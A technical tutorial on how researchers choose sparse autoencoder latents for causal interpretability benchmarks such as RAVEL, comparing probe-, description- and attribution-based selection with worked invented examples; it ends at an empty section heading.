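# Choosing Which Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Test on Causal Benchmarks

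## What latent selection is and where it enters a causal benchmark

Latent selection is the step where a researcher decides which units, or latents, of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) stand for a named concept. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Interpretability researchers train SAEs on language models because a single dimension of a model's activations usually responds to several unrelated concepts, and they hope each latent will correspond to just one.

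Suppose a language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France", and a researcher wants to know whether some group of latents in an SAE trained on that model carries the country of a city. The SAE has 16,384 latents, the same number as the one Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained for Llama2-7B in *RAVEL*. The latents have index numbers but no names, because the SAE was trained without labels. The researcher tests a group by changing its latents and checking whether the answer changes from "France" to another country while other facts about Paris stay the same. Before running this test, she has to choose which latents belong to the group. Another researcher with the same SAE may choose a different group and report a different score.

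### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token. Call that vector x. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the word *neuron* for any single dimension of such a vector. The basic SAE, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, works on x in two steps (the letters here are simplified):

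h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves a long list h of activations. The second line is the decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector. Each latent therefore has two parts, as *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) explains: a number hⱼ for how strongly latent j is active on the current token, and a column dⱼ of the matrix D, which is a fixed direction in the model's activation space. Training minimises

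‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets how much the second counts. Nothing in this formula refers to countries or cities.

The reconstruction is never quite right. The difference ε = x − x̂ is the *reconstruction error term*, and with it the decomposition becomes exact:

x = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + c + ε

The SAE error ε in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x. Training a bigger SAE may not remove it, because *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a component of the error that stays constant as SAEs grow at a fixed sparsity. No selection of latents can capture information that the model stores in ε.

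### Interventions on chosen units

The benchmarks test a set of units by changing their values and reading the model's output. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, the source input, and records the values of the units. She then runs the model on a second prompt, the base input, and sets the same units to the recorded values. Huang and colleagues prefer this to arbitrary changes because the units take only values that some real input produces.

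*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines *ablation* as setting a latent to zero or to a reference mean. Karvonen and colleagues point out that altering a few important latents can be enough to change an answer even when many latents share the concept, but zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the selected set includes all of those latents. A short list of latents could therefore do well in an interchange test and badly in an ablation test.

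Neither operation is specific to SAEs. A researcher can also swap neurons, which requires no encoder, or directions trained for the purpose, usually with *distributed alignment search* (DAS). DAS starts from random orthogonal directions in the activation space. It replaces the base vector's components along those directions with the source vector's, compares the model's output with the answer the swap should produce, and adjusts the directions to reduce the mismatch. Mueller and colleagues note that DAS needs no separate selection step because it constructs its directions for one variable from the start. Because DAS is trained with this supervision, researchers treat its score as a *skyline*, an estimate of what is attainable, when they judge the score of an SAE trained without labels.

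### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL dataset (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) for such tests. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has its own attributes, which for the 3,552 cities are country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

An attribute prompt names a city and ends where one of the city's attributes should follow, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Entity prompts, which Huang and colleagues took from Wikipedia, mention a city without prompting for an attribute, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The base input is always an attribute prompt, because the score depends on its completion. The source input can be either kind.

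Huang and colleagues keep the cities and templates on which the model is most often right, so that a wrong answer after an intervention is unlikely to be one the model would have given anyway. For Llama2-7B, this left 800 cities and 90 templates, with 97.1% accuracy. Filtering can leave few cities when the model is weak. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) kept only 40 cities after dropping those whose country and continent the model could not identify and those whose names span several tokens. The dataset also has two kinds of train–test split, one that holds out cities and one that holds out prompt templates, so that the chosen units are tested on cities or templates that were not used to choose them.

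For a target attribute A, the three scores are:

- **Cause**: on base prompts about A, the share of interventions after which the model gives the source entity's value.
- **Isolation**: on base prompts about the other attributes, the share of interventions after which the model still gives the base entity's value, averaged over those attributes.
- **Disentangle**: (Cause + Isolation) / 2.

A perfect score may be impossible. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate in Llama2-7B with all five supervised methods they tried, and they treat this as information about how the model stores the two facts. Karvonen and colleagues used trained directions and a trained mask together to estimate the best achievable score on their own version of the test, which came to 0.87.

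That version is one of several. Huang and colleagues average over all five entity types. Karvonen and colleagues use cities (country, continent, language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field, gender). Mueller and colleagues use only cities, with the same three attributes, and report a single accuracy over base prompts, half of which query the intervened attribute. Their accuracy therefore gives equal weight to changing the target attribute and preserving the others, much as Disentangle does. Because the versions differ, the same score in two papers does not indicate the same performance.

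### Paris and Tokyo by hand

Suppose the target is the country. The source input is "Tokyo is a large city", and the two base inputs are "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak". After a successful intervention, the language model should complete the first with "Japan" and the second with "French". No real city fits both answers. They come from a simple causal model in which each attribute is a separate variable and the prompt determines which one is reported. In that causal model, changing the country to Japan leaves the language as French.

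The table shows invented numbers for an SAE in which only four latents matter for these prompts. The researcher does not know the values in the last column.

| Latent | Activation at "Paris" | Activation at "Tokyo" | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | towards "France" |
| B | 0 | 6 | towards "Japan" |
| C | 3 | 0 | towards "French" |
| D | 0 | 4 | towards "Japanese" |

If she selects A and B, the intervention sets A from 5 to 0 and B from 0 to 6, and leaves C at 3 and D at 0. The vector at "Paris" loses 5 units of A's direction and gains 6 of B's. The country prompt now yields "Japan" and the language prompt still yields "French". Other selections from the same SAE turn out differently:

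| Selected latents | Country prompt | Language prompt | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Japan | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | Japan | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| none | France | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, D | France | Japanese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE is the same in every row. The table also shows that a Disentangle score of 0.5 does not indicate partial success, since swapping everything or nothing can produce it.

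Some real results resemble these rows. When Huang and colleagues tested their SAE on unseen cities, the latents chosen for language had an Isolation score of 91.8% and a Cause score of 5.0%, which average 48.4% even though the intervention had almost no effect. The latents chosen for country scored 40.4% and 70.0%, averaging 55.2%. They usually changed the country but disturbed other attributes more often than not. The two averages are only about seven points apart, although the interventions failed in opposite ways, which is a good reason to read Cause and Isolation separately.

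### The steps of an evaluation

1. **Choose the model, the layer and the token.** Huang and colleagues intervene at the last token of the entity's name, where the model has probably gathered what it has on the entity, and use layer 16 for city attributes. Mueller and colleagues search over layers and a few token positions, and report both the best layer and the average.
2. **Encode.** Run the model on the base and source inputs, take the vector at the chosen place in each, and pass both through the SAE's encoder.
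3. **Select latents.** Using training data only, fix the set S of latents that will stand for the attribute.
4. **Intervene.** In the base input's list of activations, replace the entries in S with the source input's entries. Decode the edited list, put the resulting vector back into the model and let it finish the prompt.
5. **Score.** Repeat over held-out pairs and compute Cause, Isolation and Disentangle.

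Step 4 hides a decision about the error term. If the researcher adds ε back after decoding, the edited vector is the original x plus the changes in the selected latents:

x′ = x + Σ (hⱼ(source) − hⱼ(base)) dⱼ, summed over j in S

With S empty, x′ equals x and the model behaves normally. If she leaves out ε, an empty S gives x̂ instead, and the model may answer wrongly before she swaps any latents. Chaudhary and Geiger measured this damage by running GPT-2 small on reconstructed vectors with no intervention. At layer 1, on the prompts for the country test, the model kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities with one public SAE and 56% with another. The second SAE scored 43% on disentangling country from continent, less than an untouched model would score, plausibly in part because it reconstructs poorly.

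Guo and colleagues keep the error term in their interventions. Karvonen and colleagues typically keep it in their ablation tests but omit it in RAVEL, where they found that including it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. This difference is small but large enough to matter when two SAEs have close scores, and readers cannot tell from a score alone whether the error term was included.

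### A score for the dictionary and the selection together

Mueller and colleagues distinguish the *featurizer*, the function that maps a hidden vector into a new set of units, from the subset of units aligned with a causal variable. The SAE supplies the featurizer (which many papers call the dictionary), and step 3 selects the subset. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the same benchmark, describes an entry as a featurizer plus a location in the model. The organisers score each entry by intervening on the concept in the featurized space. In all of these set-ups, an SAE receives a causal score only after a subset of its latents has been selected.

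A low score can therefore mean either that the SAE has no latents that separate country from language or that the selection procedure missed them. High scores are also ambiguous. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some components frozen at random values reached RAVEL disentanglement scores equivalent to those of fully trained SAEs. One possible explanation is that a selection procedure can find directions that score well among tens of thousands, whether or not training has made those directions meaningful.

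Benchmark scores can vary between runs even when the SAE is fixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench version of RAVEL five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. Disentangle had a mean of 0.706 and a standard deviation of only 0.001, while Cause had a standard deviation of 0.019. Since Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolation, Isolation must have fallen in the runs where Cause rose. This would fit runs that selected slightly different sets of latents, though Chanin does not trace the spread to latent selection.

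Researchers carry out step 3 in three main ways. The first is to choose latents whose activations predict the attribute in labelled examples, as Huang et al. did with a linear classifier, or whose written descriptions mention it. The second is to use attribution to estimate how much changing each latent would change a chosen output, then keep the latents with the largest estimates. The third is to learn a mask by training one number per latent on interchange interventions until each number settles near 0 or 1, as Karvonen et al. and Mueller et al. do.

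## Selecting latents with labelled examples or written descriptions

The simplest procedures select latents based only on when they fire. The researcher runs texts through the language model and the SAE, records the activations, and picks latents that are active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. This takes little compute because she doesn't change anything inside the model while choosing. On one graphics card, Karvonen and colleagues needed about 3 minutes per SAE for a test that only reads activations, and 45 minutes for their version of RAVEL.

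Each procedure needs one activation per latent for every example. In RAVEL, this can be the activation at the last token of the city's name. For a longer passage, the researcher has to combine the latent's activations on many tokens into one number. Karvonen and colleagues average them, which gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum.

### Scoring a latent by its firing

Suppose the researcher from the Paris example looks for latents that stand for "in France". She labels three French cities as positive examples and three cities elsewhere as negative ones. Latent A pushes the model towards "France", as before. Latents E and F are new, and swapping them has no effect on any answer. The numbers are again invented.

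| Latent | Paris, Lyon, Nice | Tokyo, Rome, Cairo | Mean difference | AUROC | Share of cities on which it fires (French / other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 67% / 0% |
| E | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 100% / 0% |
| F | 12, 9, 9 | 8, 10, 0 | 4.0 | 0.78 | 100% / 67% |

**Mean difference.** With P for the positive examples and N for the negative ones, the score of latent j is

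Δⱼ = (average of hⱼ over P) − (average of hⱼ over N)

The researcher keeps the k latents with the largest scores. Karvonen and colleagues use this rule in a test called sparse probing, with k set to 1, 2 or 5. They use 4,000 training examples for each of 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biography describes a member of a given profession. They then fit a small classifier on the chosen latents and measure its accuracy, which tests detection without any intervention. The rule favours latents with large activations, so F comes first in the table although it also fires strongly on Tokyo and Rome.

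**AUROC.** The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example has a higher activation than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROCⱼ = Pr(hⱼ(p) > hⱼ(n)) + ½ Pr(hⱼ(p) = hⱼ(n))

A latent unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5, and one that separates the examples perfectly scores 1. The score uses the same data as the mean difference but depends only on the order of the activations, so a latent like E that fires weakly but reliably scores higher than one that fires strongly but inconsistently.

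A ranks lower because it does not fire on Nice. Latents in real SAEs have similar gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, in which a general latent does not fire on some of its examples because a more specific latent covers them. They give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%.

**L1-penalised probe.** Here the researcher fits one linear classifier to all the latents together. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, a logistic version minimises

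Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·h(i) + b))) + α‖w‖₁

and she keeps every latent whose weight wⱼ exceeds a small cut-off. The penalty α pushes most weights to zero, so it sets the size of the selection. An attribute with many values, such as country, needs labels for all the values and a set of weights for each.

The probe is closely related to the mean difference. When α is very large, all the weights are zero. As the researcher lowers α, the first latent to receive a weight is the one with the largest absolute mean difference, because at zero weights the slope of the loss with respect to wⱼ is proportional to Δⱼ. After that, the two methods differ, because the probe gives weight to another latent only if it improves on the prediction from those already included. If two latents fire on the same French cities, the probe may keep one and drop the other, whereas a ranking by mean difference would place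 them side by side. Dropping a redundant latent is fine for a classifier but can hurt in a causal test, because the dropped latent still pushes the model towards "France" after the swap.

**Firing frequency.** The fourth rule compares two bodies of text, one about the concept and one about other things. For a corpus D, let

fⱼ(D) = share of tokens in D on which hⱼ > 0

The researcher discards latents that fire too often on the general corpus and ranks the rest by how often they fire on the corpus about the concept. She needs a corpus in which the concept is common, but not labels for individual examples. She would discard F and rank E first under this rule.

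In this small example, none of the rules ranks A first, although A is the only one of the three that would change the model's answer.

### The probe in the original RAVEL experiments

Huang and colleagues chose latents with an L1-penalised probe when they introduced RAVEL in 2024. They trained a separate SAE for each entity type, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that each mention an entity from the training set. Each SAE had four latents per dimension of Llama2-7B's 4,096-dimensional hidden state. For every attribute, they fitted a linear classifier on the latents and selected those with a weight above a cut-off. They repeated this with different penalties, which selected from about 1% to about half of the latents, and chose the penalty that performed best on development data. The best penalty differed between attributes.

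Swapping the selected latents gave Disentangle scores, averaged over the five entity types, of 48.6% on unseen entities and 46.8% on unseen prompt templates. These are close to the score of about 48% that the model would get without any intervention. In that case, its Cause score would be close to zero, and its Isolation score would be close to its accuracy on the prompts, which averages 95% over the five types.

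One reason may be that a classifier can fit the labels by recognising individual cities, since the city data contain 158 countries and 317 values of longitude. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the full hidden state at layer 7. The probes predicted longitude correctly for 100% of familiar cities in new templates, but for only 13% of new cities. For country, the figures were 100% and 78%. A classifier on latents could fit the labels in the same way, and so select latents that identify a city but don't carry its longitude.

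The classifier is trained only on activations and labels, but its penalty is chosen using a development score from interventions. The full procedure therefore uses some causal information, though only to choose among a few candidate sets.

### Biology latents in SAEBench

SAEBench applies the frequency rule to *unlearning*, the removal of selected knowledge from a model. The corpus about the concept, or forget set, is biology text from the WMDP-bio collection, and the general corpus, or retain set, is WikiText. Karvonen and colleagues clamp each selected latent to a negative value wherever it fires. They then test the model on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy should drop on the dangerous biology questions but not on MMLU.

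The frequency rule requires choosing how often a latent may fire on the retain set before it is discarded, how many latents to keep, and how strongly to clamp them. SAEBench tests two retain thresholds, two latent counts and four clamp multipliers, for a total of 16 settings per SAE, and reports the best result among the settings that preserve general accuracy.

The score therefore describes an SAE at its most favourable setting. The best of 16 noisy results will tend to be higher than a typical one, and two SAEs may reach their best results with different numbers of latents. Readers need all 16 results to judge how sensitive the method is to selection. The evidence is also limited because Gemma-2-2B, the main model in SAEBench, performed well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets for the measurement to be meaningful.

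### Searching written descriptions

A researcher without labelled examples can search descriptions of latents instead. Language models have written these for the latents in many public SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such SAEs, publishes them. She could search for "names of countries" and test the latents that match.

The descriptions are based on when each latent fires. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model reads passages on which the latent fires, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a short explanation. A second model then receives that explanation with 14 unlabelled passages, ten drawn at random and four on which the latent fires, and predicts which ones activate it. This checks whether the description predicts when the latent fires, but neither step measures the latent's effect on the output of the model being studied. Searching the descriptions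 therefore still selects latents by when they fire, using a language model's summary instead of labels.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works. It tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model to write about that concept. It uses Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with SAEs from the public GemmaScope collection.

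Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each model and layer from the Neuronpedia descriptions and had another language model write examples for each concept. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which express it. The detection test includes harder negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

Wu and colleagues evaluate the SAE in two ways. The plain baseline involves no search. Each concept began as the description of a latent, so the baseline presumably uses that latent, although they do not say so explicitly. The second variant, SAE-A, ignores the description. It computes an AUROC for every latent from its maximum activation on each of the 144 training texts, then uses the latent with the highest AUROC.

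To steer, they add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it responds to an instruction. A judge model gives the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls the whole score down.

| How the latent is chosen | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
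|---|---|---|
| By its description (SAE) | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| By AUROC on 144 labelled texts (SAE-A) | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The labelled texts made a large difference to detection. The SAEs contained latents that tracked the concepts well, but the descriptions often pointed to different ones. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to the descriptions, which tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract concepts. The baseline also had an advantage, because every concept was guaranteed to have a latent with a matching description. A RAVEL researcher who starts from "country of a city" may find no matching description or many.

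Steering did not improve. SAE-A beat the plain baseline 48.8% of the time, counting ties as half, and Wu and colleagues conclude that better classification does not directly lead to better steering. The comparison is fairly clean because the two methods differ only in the choice of latent, with the same SAEs, concepts and steering method. However, both steering scores are very low on a scale that runs to 2, so the benefit of a good selection would be hard to detect. The result also applies to RAVEL only by analogy, because steering adds a direction at a tuned strength, whereas RAVEL swaps in the value a latent takes on another input.

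Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They replace the machine-made descriptions with tags that people gave to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each post they compute the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and they predict the tag whenever that share exceeds a threshold τ. They score the match between tag and latent with a version of the F1 measure:

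F1 = max over τ of 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN count the correct predictions, the false alarms and the misses. The factor c adjusts for how common the tag is, so scores for rare and common tags are comparable. It equals (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π)), where π is the share of posts that carry the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so each false alarm counts as much as ten misses. The measure therefore strongly favours latents that rarely fire on posts without the tag.

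Jørgensen and Hansen then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, apply an output score as a proxy for how well a latent steers, and keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They report that these latents steer almost as well as LoRA, a standard finetuning method, but less well than prompting. Because of the output score, the full pipeline does not select by firing patterns alone. But when they used only the parts of the pipeline based on firing patterns, they also found the selected latents "surprisingly causal of their identified labels".

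This is evidence that choosing latents by when they fire can find ones with causal effects, though the task is somewhat easier than a causal benchmark. The pipeline looks at thousands of possible pairs and keeps the 50 that match best, so a tag with no good latent drops out. RAVEL fixes the attributes in advance, so the researcher has to find latents for an attribute such as longitude whether or not the SAE has good ones.

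### Latents that detect a concept without driving the output

The encoder determines when a latent fires, but the effect of a swap depends on the latent's decoder direction and how later layers use it. A latent's firing pattern therefore doesn't necessarily determine its effect. For example, a latent may fire on every French city and nothing else, even though later layers don't use its direction to produce the country. Latent E in the invented table is like this. If the researcher selects only E, neither answer changes, and she gets a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, the same scores as if she had selected no latents.

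Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on a model that uses signals from the IceCube neutrino detector to estimate the direction each particle came from. They ranked latents by AUROC and mean difference and checked the top-ranked ones on held-out data. One latent separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.911. Its AUROC was still 0.79 after they matched the two groups on brightness, number of pulses and other properties that might have explained the result.

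Setting this latent to zero shifted the model's angular error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents with similar firing rates. Replacing the whole hidden vector with its average moved the predicted direction by 56.4 degrees. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also wrote the values typical of clean events into noisy ones, and the predictions stayed the same. The part of the model that predicts direction has no input other than this vector, so backup routes outside it cannot explain the result. Other latents in the vector could still duplicate the information, but removing whole families of related latents also had almost no effect in most of the study's SAEs.

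They also found the opposite case, a latent that failed their tests as a detector of brightness, yet setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0 degrees on bright, clean events. A ranking by firing would have discarded the latent that mattered most. When they trained a second output on the same hidden vector to predict the size of the model's error, that output did depend on the bright-clean latent. Whether a latent has an effect therefore depends on which output the researcher measures. The case shows that a good detector can be inert, but the model is small and does not process language, so the case doesn't show how often this happens in a language model.

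In RAVEL, such latents would have low Cause scores and high Isolation scores, and the SAE results of Huang and colleagues often show this pattern. On unseen cities, Isolation averaged 81.9% and Cause averaged 23.7% over the six attributes. For other entity types, the latents for a verb's definition scored 93.4% on Isolation and 3.5% on Cause, and those for an object's size scored 95.0% and 3.0%.

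Inert latents are only one possible explanation. Huang and colleagues report the pair of scores with the highest average for each attribute, and a penalty that selects very few latents can get a respectable average because the intervention changes little, which keeps Isolation high. They also found that larger sets generally raise Cause and lower Isolation. A Cause score of 3.5% may therefore come from a small set that left out the latents that matter, or from information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Relaxing the penalty helps distinguish these explanations. If Cause rises as the set grows, the first selection was too small or contained the wrong latents. If Cause stays low even with half of the latents in the set, a failure of the SAE is the most likely explanation.

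Labelled examples can also select latents that affect a related attribute instead of the intended one. In the Paris example, latent C pushes the model towards "French". All three French cities in the researcher's sample are also French-speaking, so C looks like a detector of France, and a set that includes it will change the language along with the country. This problem shows up as a high Cause score with a low Isolation score. For the past tense of verbs, for example, the latents chosen by Huang and colleagues scored 87.3% on Cause and 15.4% on Isolation. The remedy is to choose negative examples that separate the two attributes. Adding Geneva, a French-speaking city outside France, would lower C's score but not A's.

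## Selecting latents by attribution

Latents A and E both fire on French cities, but only A affects the model's answer. Attribution can distinguish them because it estimates how much a chosen output would change if a latent changed.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The researcher could measure each effect directly by swapping one latent at a time and running the model again, which is known as activation patching. She first needs a single number m that summarises the output. For "Paris is in the country of", m can be the log-probability of "Japan" minus that of "France". The exact effect of swapping latent j is

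effectⱼ = m(after setting hⱼ to hⱼ(source)) − m(before)

This takes one run of the model per latent for each pair of prompts. With 16,384 latents and 1,000 pairs, she may need up to 16 million runs, although she can skip latents that are inactive on both prompts. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much faster method that treats the effect as a straight line:

attributionⱼ = (∂m/∂hⱼ) × (hⱼ(source) − hⱼ(base))

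Raising latent j by one unit adds its decoder direction dⱼ to the activation vector x, so the derivative ∂m/∂hⱼ on the base prompt equals dⱼ · g, where g is the gradient of m with respect to x. One backward pass gives g, and its dot product with each decoder direction gives the derivative for every latent. Scoring all the latents in the SAE therefore takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

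The table applies the formula to the swap from Paris to Tokyo, with invented slopes.

| Latent | Activation at "Paris" → "Tokyo" | Change | Slope of m | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (towards "France") | 5 → 0 | −5 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| B (towards "Japan") | 0 → 6 | +6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| C (towards "French") | 3 → 0 | −3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| E (no effect) | 2 → 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A and B now rank first, and E, which had a perfect AUROC, scores zero. But m covers only the country, so a latent that changes both the country and the language could still rank near the top. To find such latents, the researcher should also compute attributions on the language prompt and look for latents that score highly on both prompts.

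The gradient should come from the model as it normally runs, without the damage that an imperfect reconstruction causes. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, achieves this by replacing x with

x̃ = x + x̂ − copy(x̂)

where the software treats the copy as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the model receives exactly x, but the gradient still reaches the latents through x̂.

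The researcher averages the attributions over many pairs and then decides how many latents to keep. The scores may have no obvious cut-off. Elimadi ranked the latents of a 12,288-latent SAE on a task where a version of GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Of the 1,612 latents active at the relevant tokens, 48 accounted for half of the total absolute attribution, 193 for 80% and 343 for 90%. Keeping only 20 latents would have left out more than half of that total.

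### Where the straight line fails

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant as the latent moves from its base value to its source value. Suppose that lowering A from 5 to 2 does nothing, because the model is already confident in "France", and that each further unit of decrease raises m by 1.5. Removing A then raises m by 3.0, but the slope at 5 is zero, so attribution patching gives A a score of 0 and the researcher drops it. If the same curve applies to a swap from Tokyo to Paris, A rises from 0 to 5, and the slope at 0 gives an estimate of −7.5, which exaggerates the true effect of −3.0.

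*Integrated gradients* addresses this by measuring the slope at several points along the way and using the average:

attributionⱼ = (average of ∂m/∂hⱼ along the path from base to source) × (hⱼ(source) − hⱼ(base))

With A at 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the slopes are 0, 0, 0, −1.5 and −1.5. Their average is −0.6, and multiplying it by the change in A, −5, gives 3.0, the correct answer. If only one latent moves, the estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. The advantage also appears in LSTMs, an older type of network, where *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found integrated gradients much more resistant to saturation than multiplying the input by a single gradient.

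An option that needs less compute is to take one gradient at the midpoint of the path. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) analyses a setting in which the usual starting-point estimate has about twice the error of the midpoint estimate, with the opposite sign. However, the midpoint gradient would not help with A, because the curve is still flat at 2.5.

The measured error of attribution patching varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between model components. The fit was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. For SAE latents, *Sparse Feature Circuits* found that attribution patching was accurate in most of Pythia-70M, a small language model, but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. It therefore used integrated gradients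 with ten points. The printed formula adds the ten slopes without dividing by ten, which makes all the scores ten times larger but does not change their order.

Part of the error comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes, so its gradient is almost zero even when a large change would matter. *AtP* (2024) found many components that attribution patching missed for this reason. To correct this, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model.

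Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. If δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, then

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The components were attention heads and parts of MLP layers, not SAE latents.

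| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a name | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Integrated gradients removed most of the error when the model had to choose a name, but little of it when the model had to recall a fact. The factual tasks are the closest to RAVEL, so these results are a reason for caution on RAVEL. The comparison is loose because Zhang and Wang replaced one token of each factual prompt with a random token, whereas RAVEL swaps in values from another entity.

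Selection depends on the order of the scores, so a moderate error can be harmless if it doesn't change the order. But errors sometimes do change it. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task but ranked 27th by attribution, so a researcher keeping the top 20 would have missed it. Zhang and Wang also correct the estimate by computing ½ δᵀHδ, which needs one extra backward pass. This correction moved the head up to 12th.

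Integrated gradients remains practical for a single SAE because the latents do not depend on one another and can share backward passes. Zhang and Wang moved one attention head at a time and estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. One can also use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then swap each latent on it exactly. This removes latents with exaggerated scores, but it can't recover those that attribution missed.

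### Attribution to a probe

The output m need not come from the language model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use a linear probe trained to detect a concept in the model's activations. If P is the probe's weight vector, the score of latent j is

scoreⱼ = (dⱼ · P) × (mean of hⱼ on positive examples − mean of hⱼ on negative examples)

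The first factor is the slope of the probe's output with respect to the latent, and the second is the mean difference from the previous section. Suppose the probe distinguishes French cities from others:

| Latent | dⱼ · P | Mean on French cities | Mean on other cities | Mean difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

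Ranking by mean difference would put latent 2 far ahead, although its direction is almost perpendicular to the probe's. Ranking by dⱼ · P alone would put latent 3 first, although it is about equally active on all cities. The combined score ranks latent 1 first because its activation differs between the two groups and also affects the probe's output.

Zeroing latent 1 lowers the probe's output by an average of 2.0 on French cities and 0.5 on cities elsewhere. This shrinks the gap between the two groups by 1.5, which is the latent's score. The scores of all the latents add up to the whole gap in the probe's output on the reconstructed activations.

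This calculation is exact because a linear probe has the same slope everywhere. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, show that integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, another common attribution method, give identical scores for a linear probe. The dot product works only if the probe reads the same layer that the SAE reconstructs. A probe at a later layer requires attribution patching, which takes extra passes through the model.

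The score is exact for the probe, but the language model may use the latent differently or not at all. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on GPT-2 Small, with an SAE at layer 7 and a probe for whether a film review is positive. They ranked 116 latents by attribution to the probe, then raised each latent's activation and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The rank correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the effect was 0.26, and it fell to −0.05 when they took the direction of the effect into account.

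They repeated the test with a small neural network as the probe, so that the attribution methods could disagree. The methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right latents. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and raising a latent differs from swapping it, so the correlations may not hold for RAVEL. But they do show that attribution to a probe can't replace attribution to the model's own answer.

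### Human judgement in SHIFT

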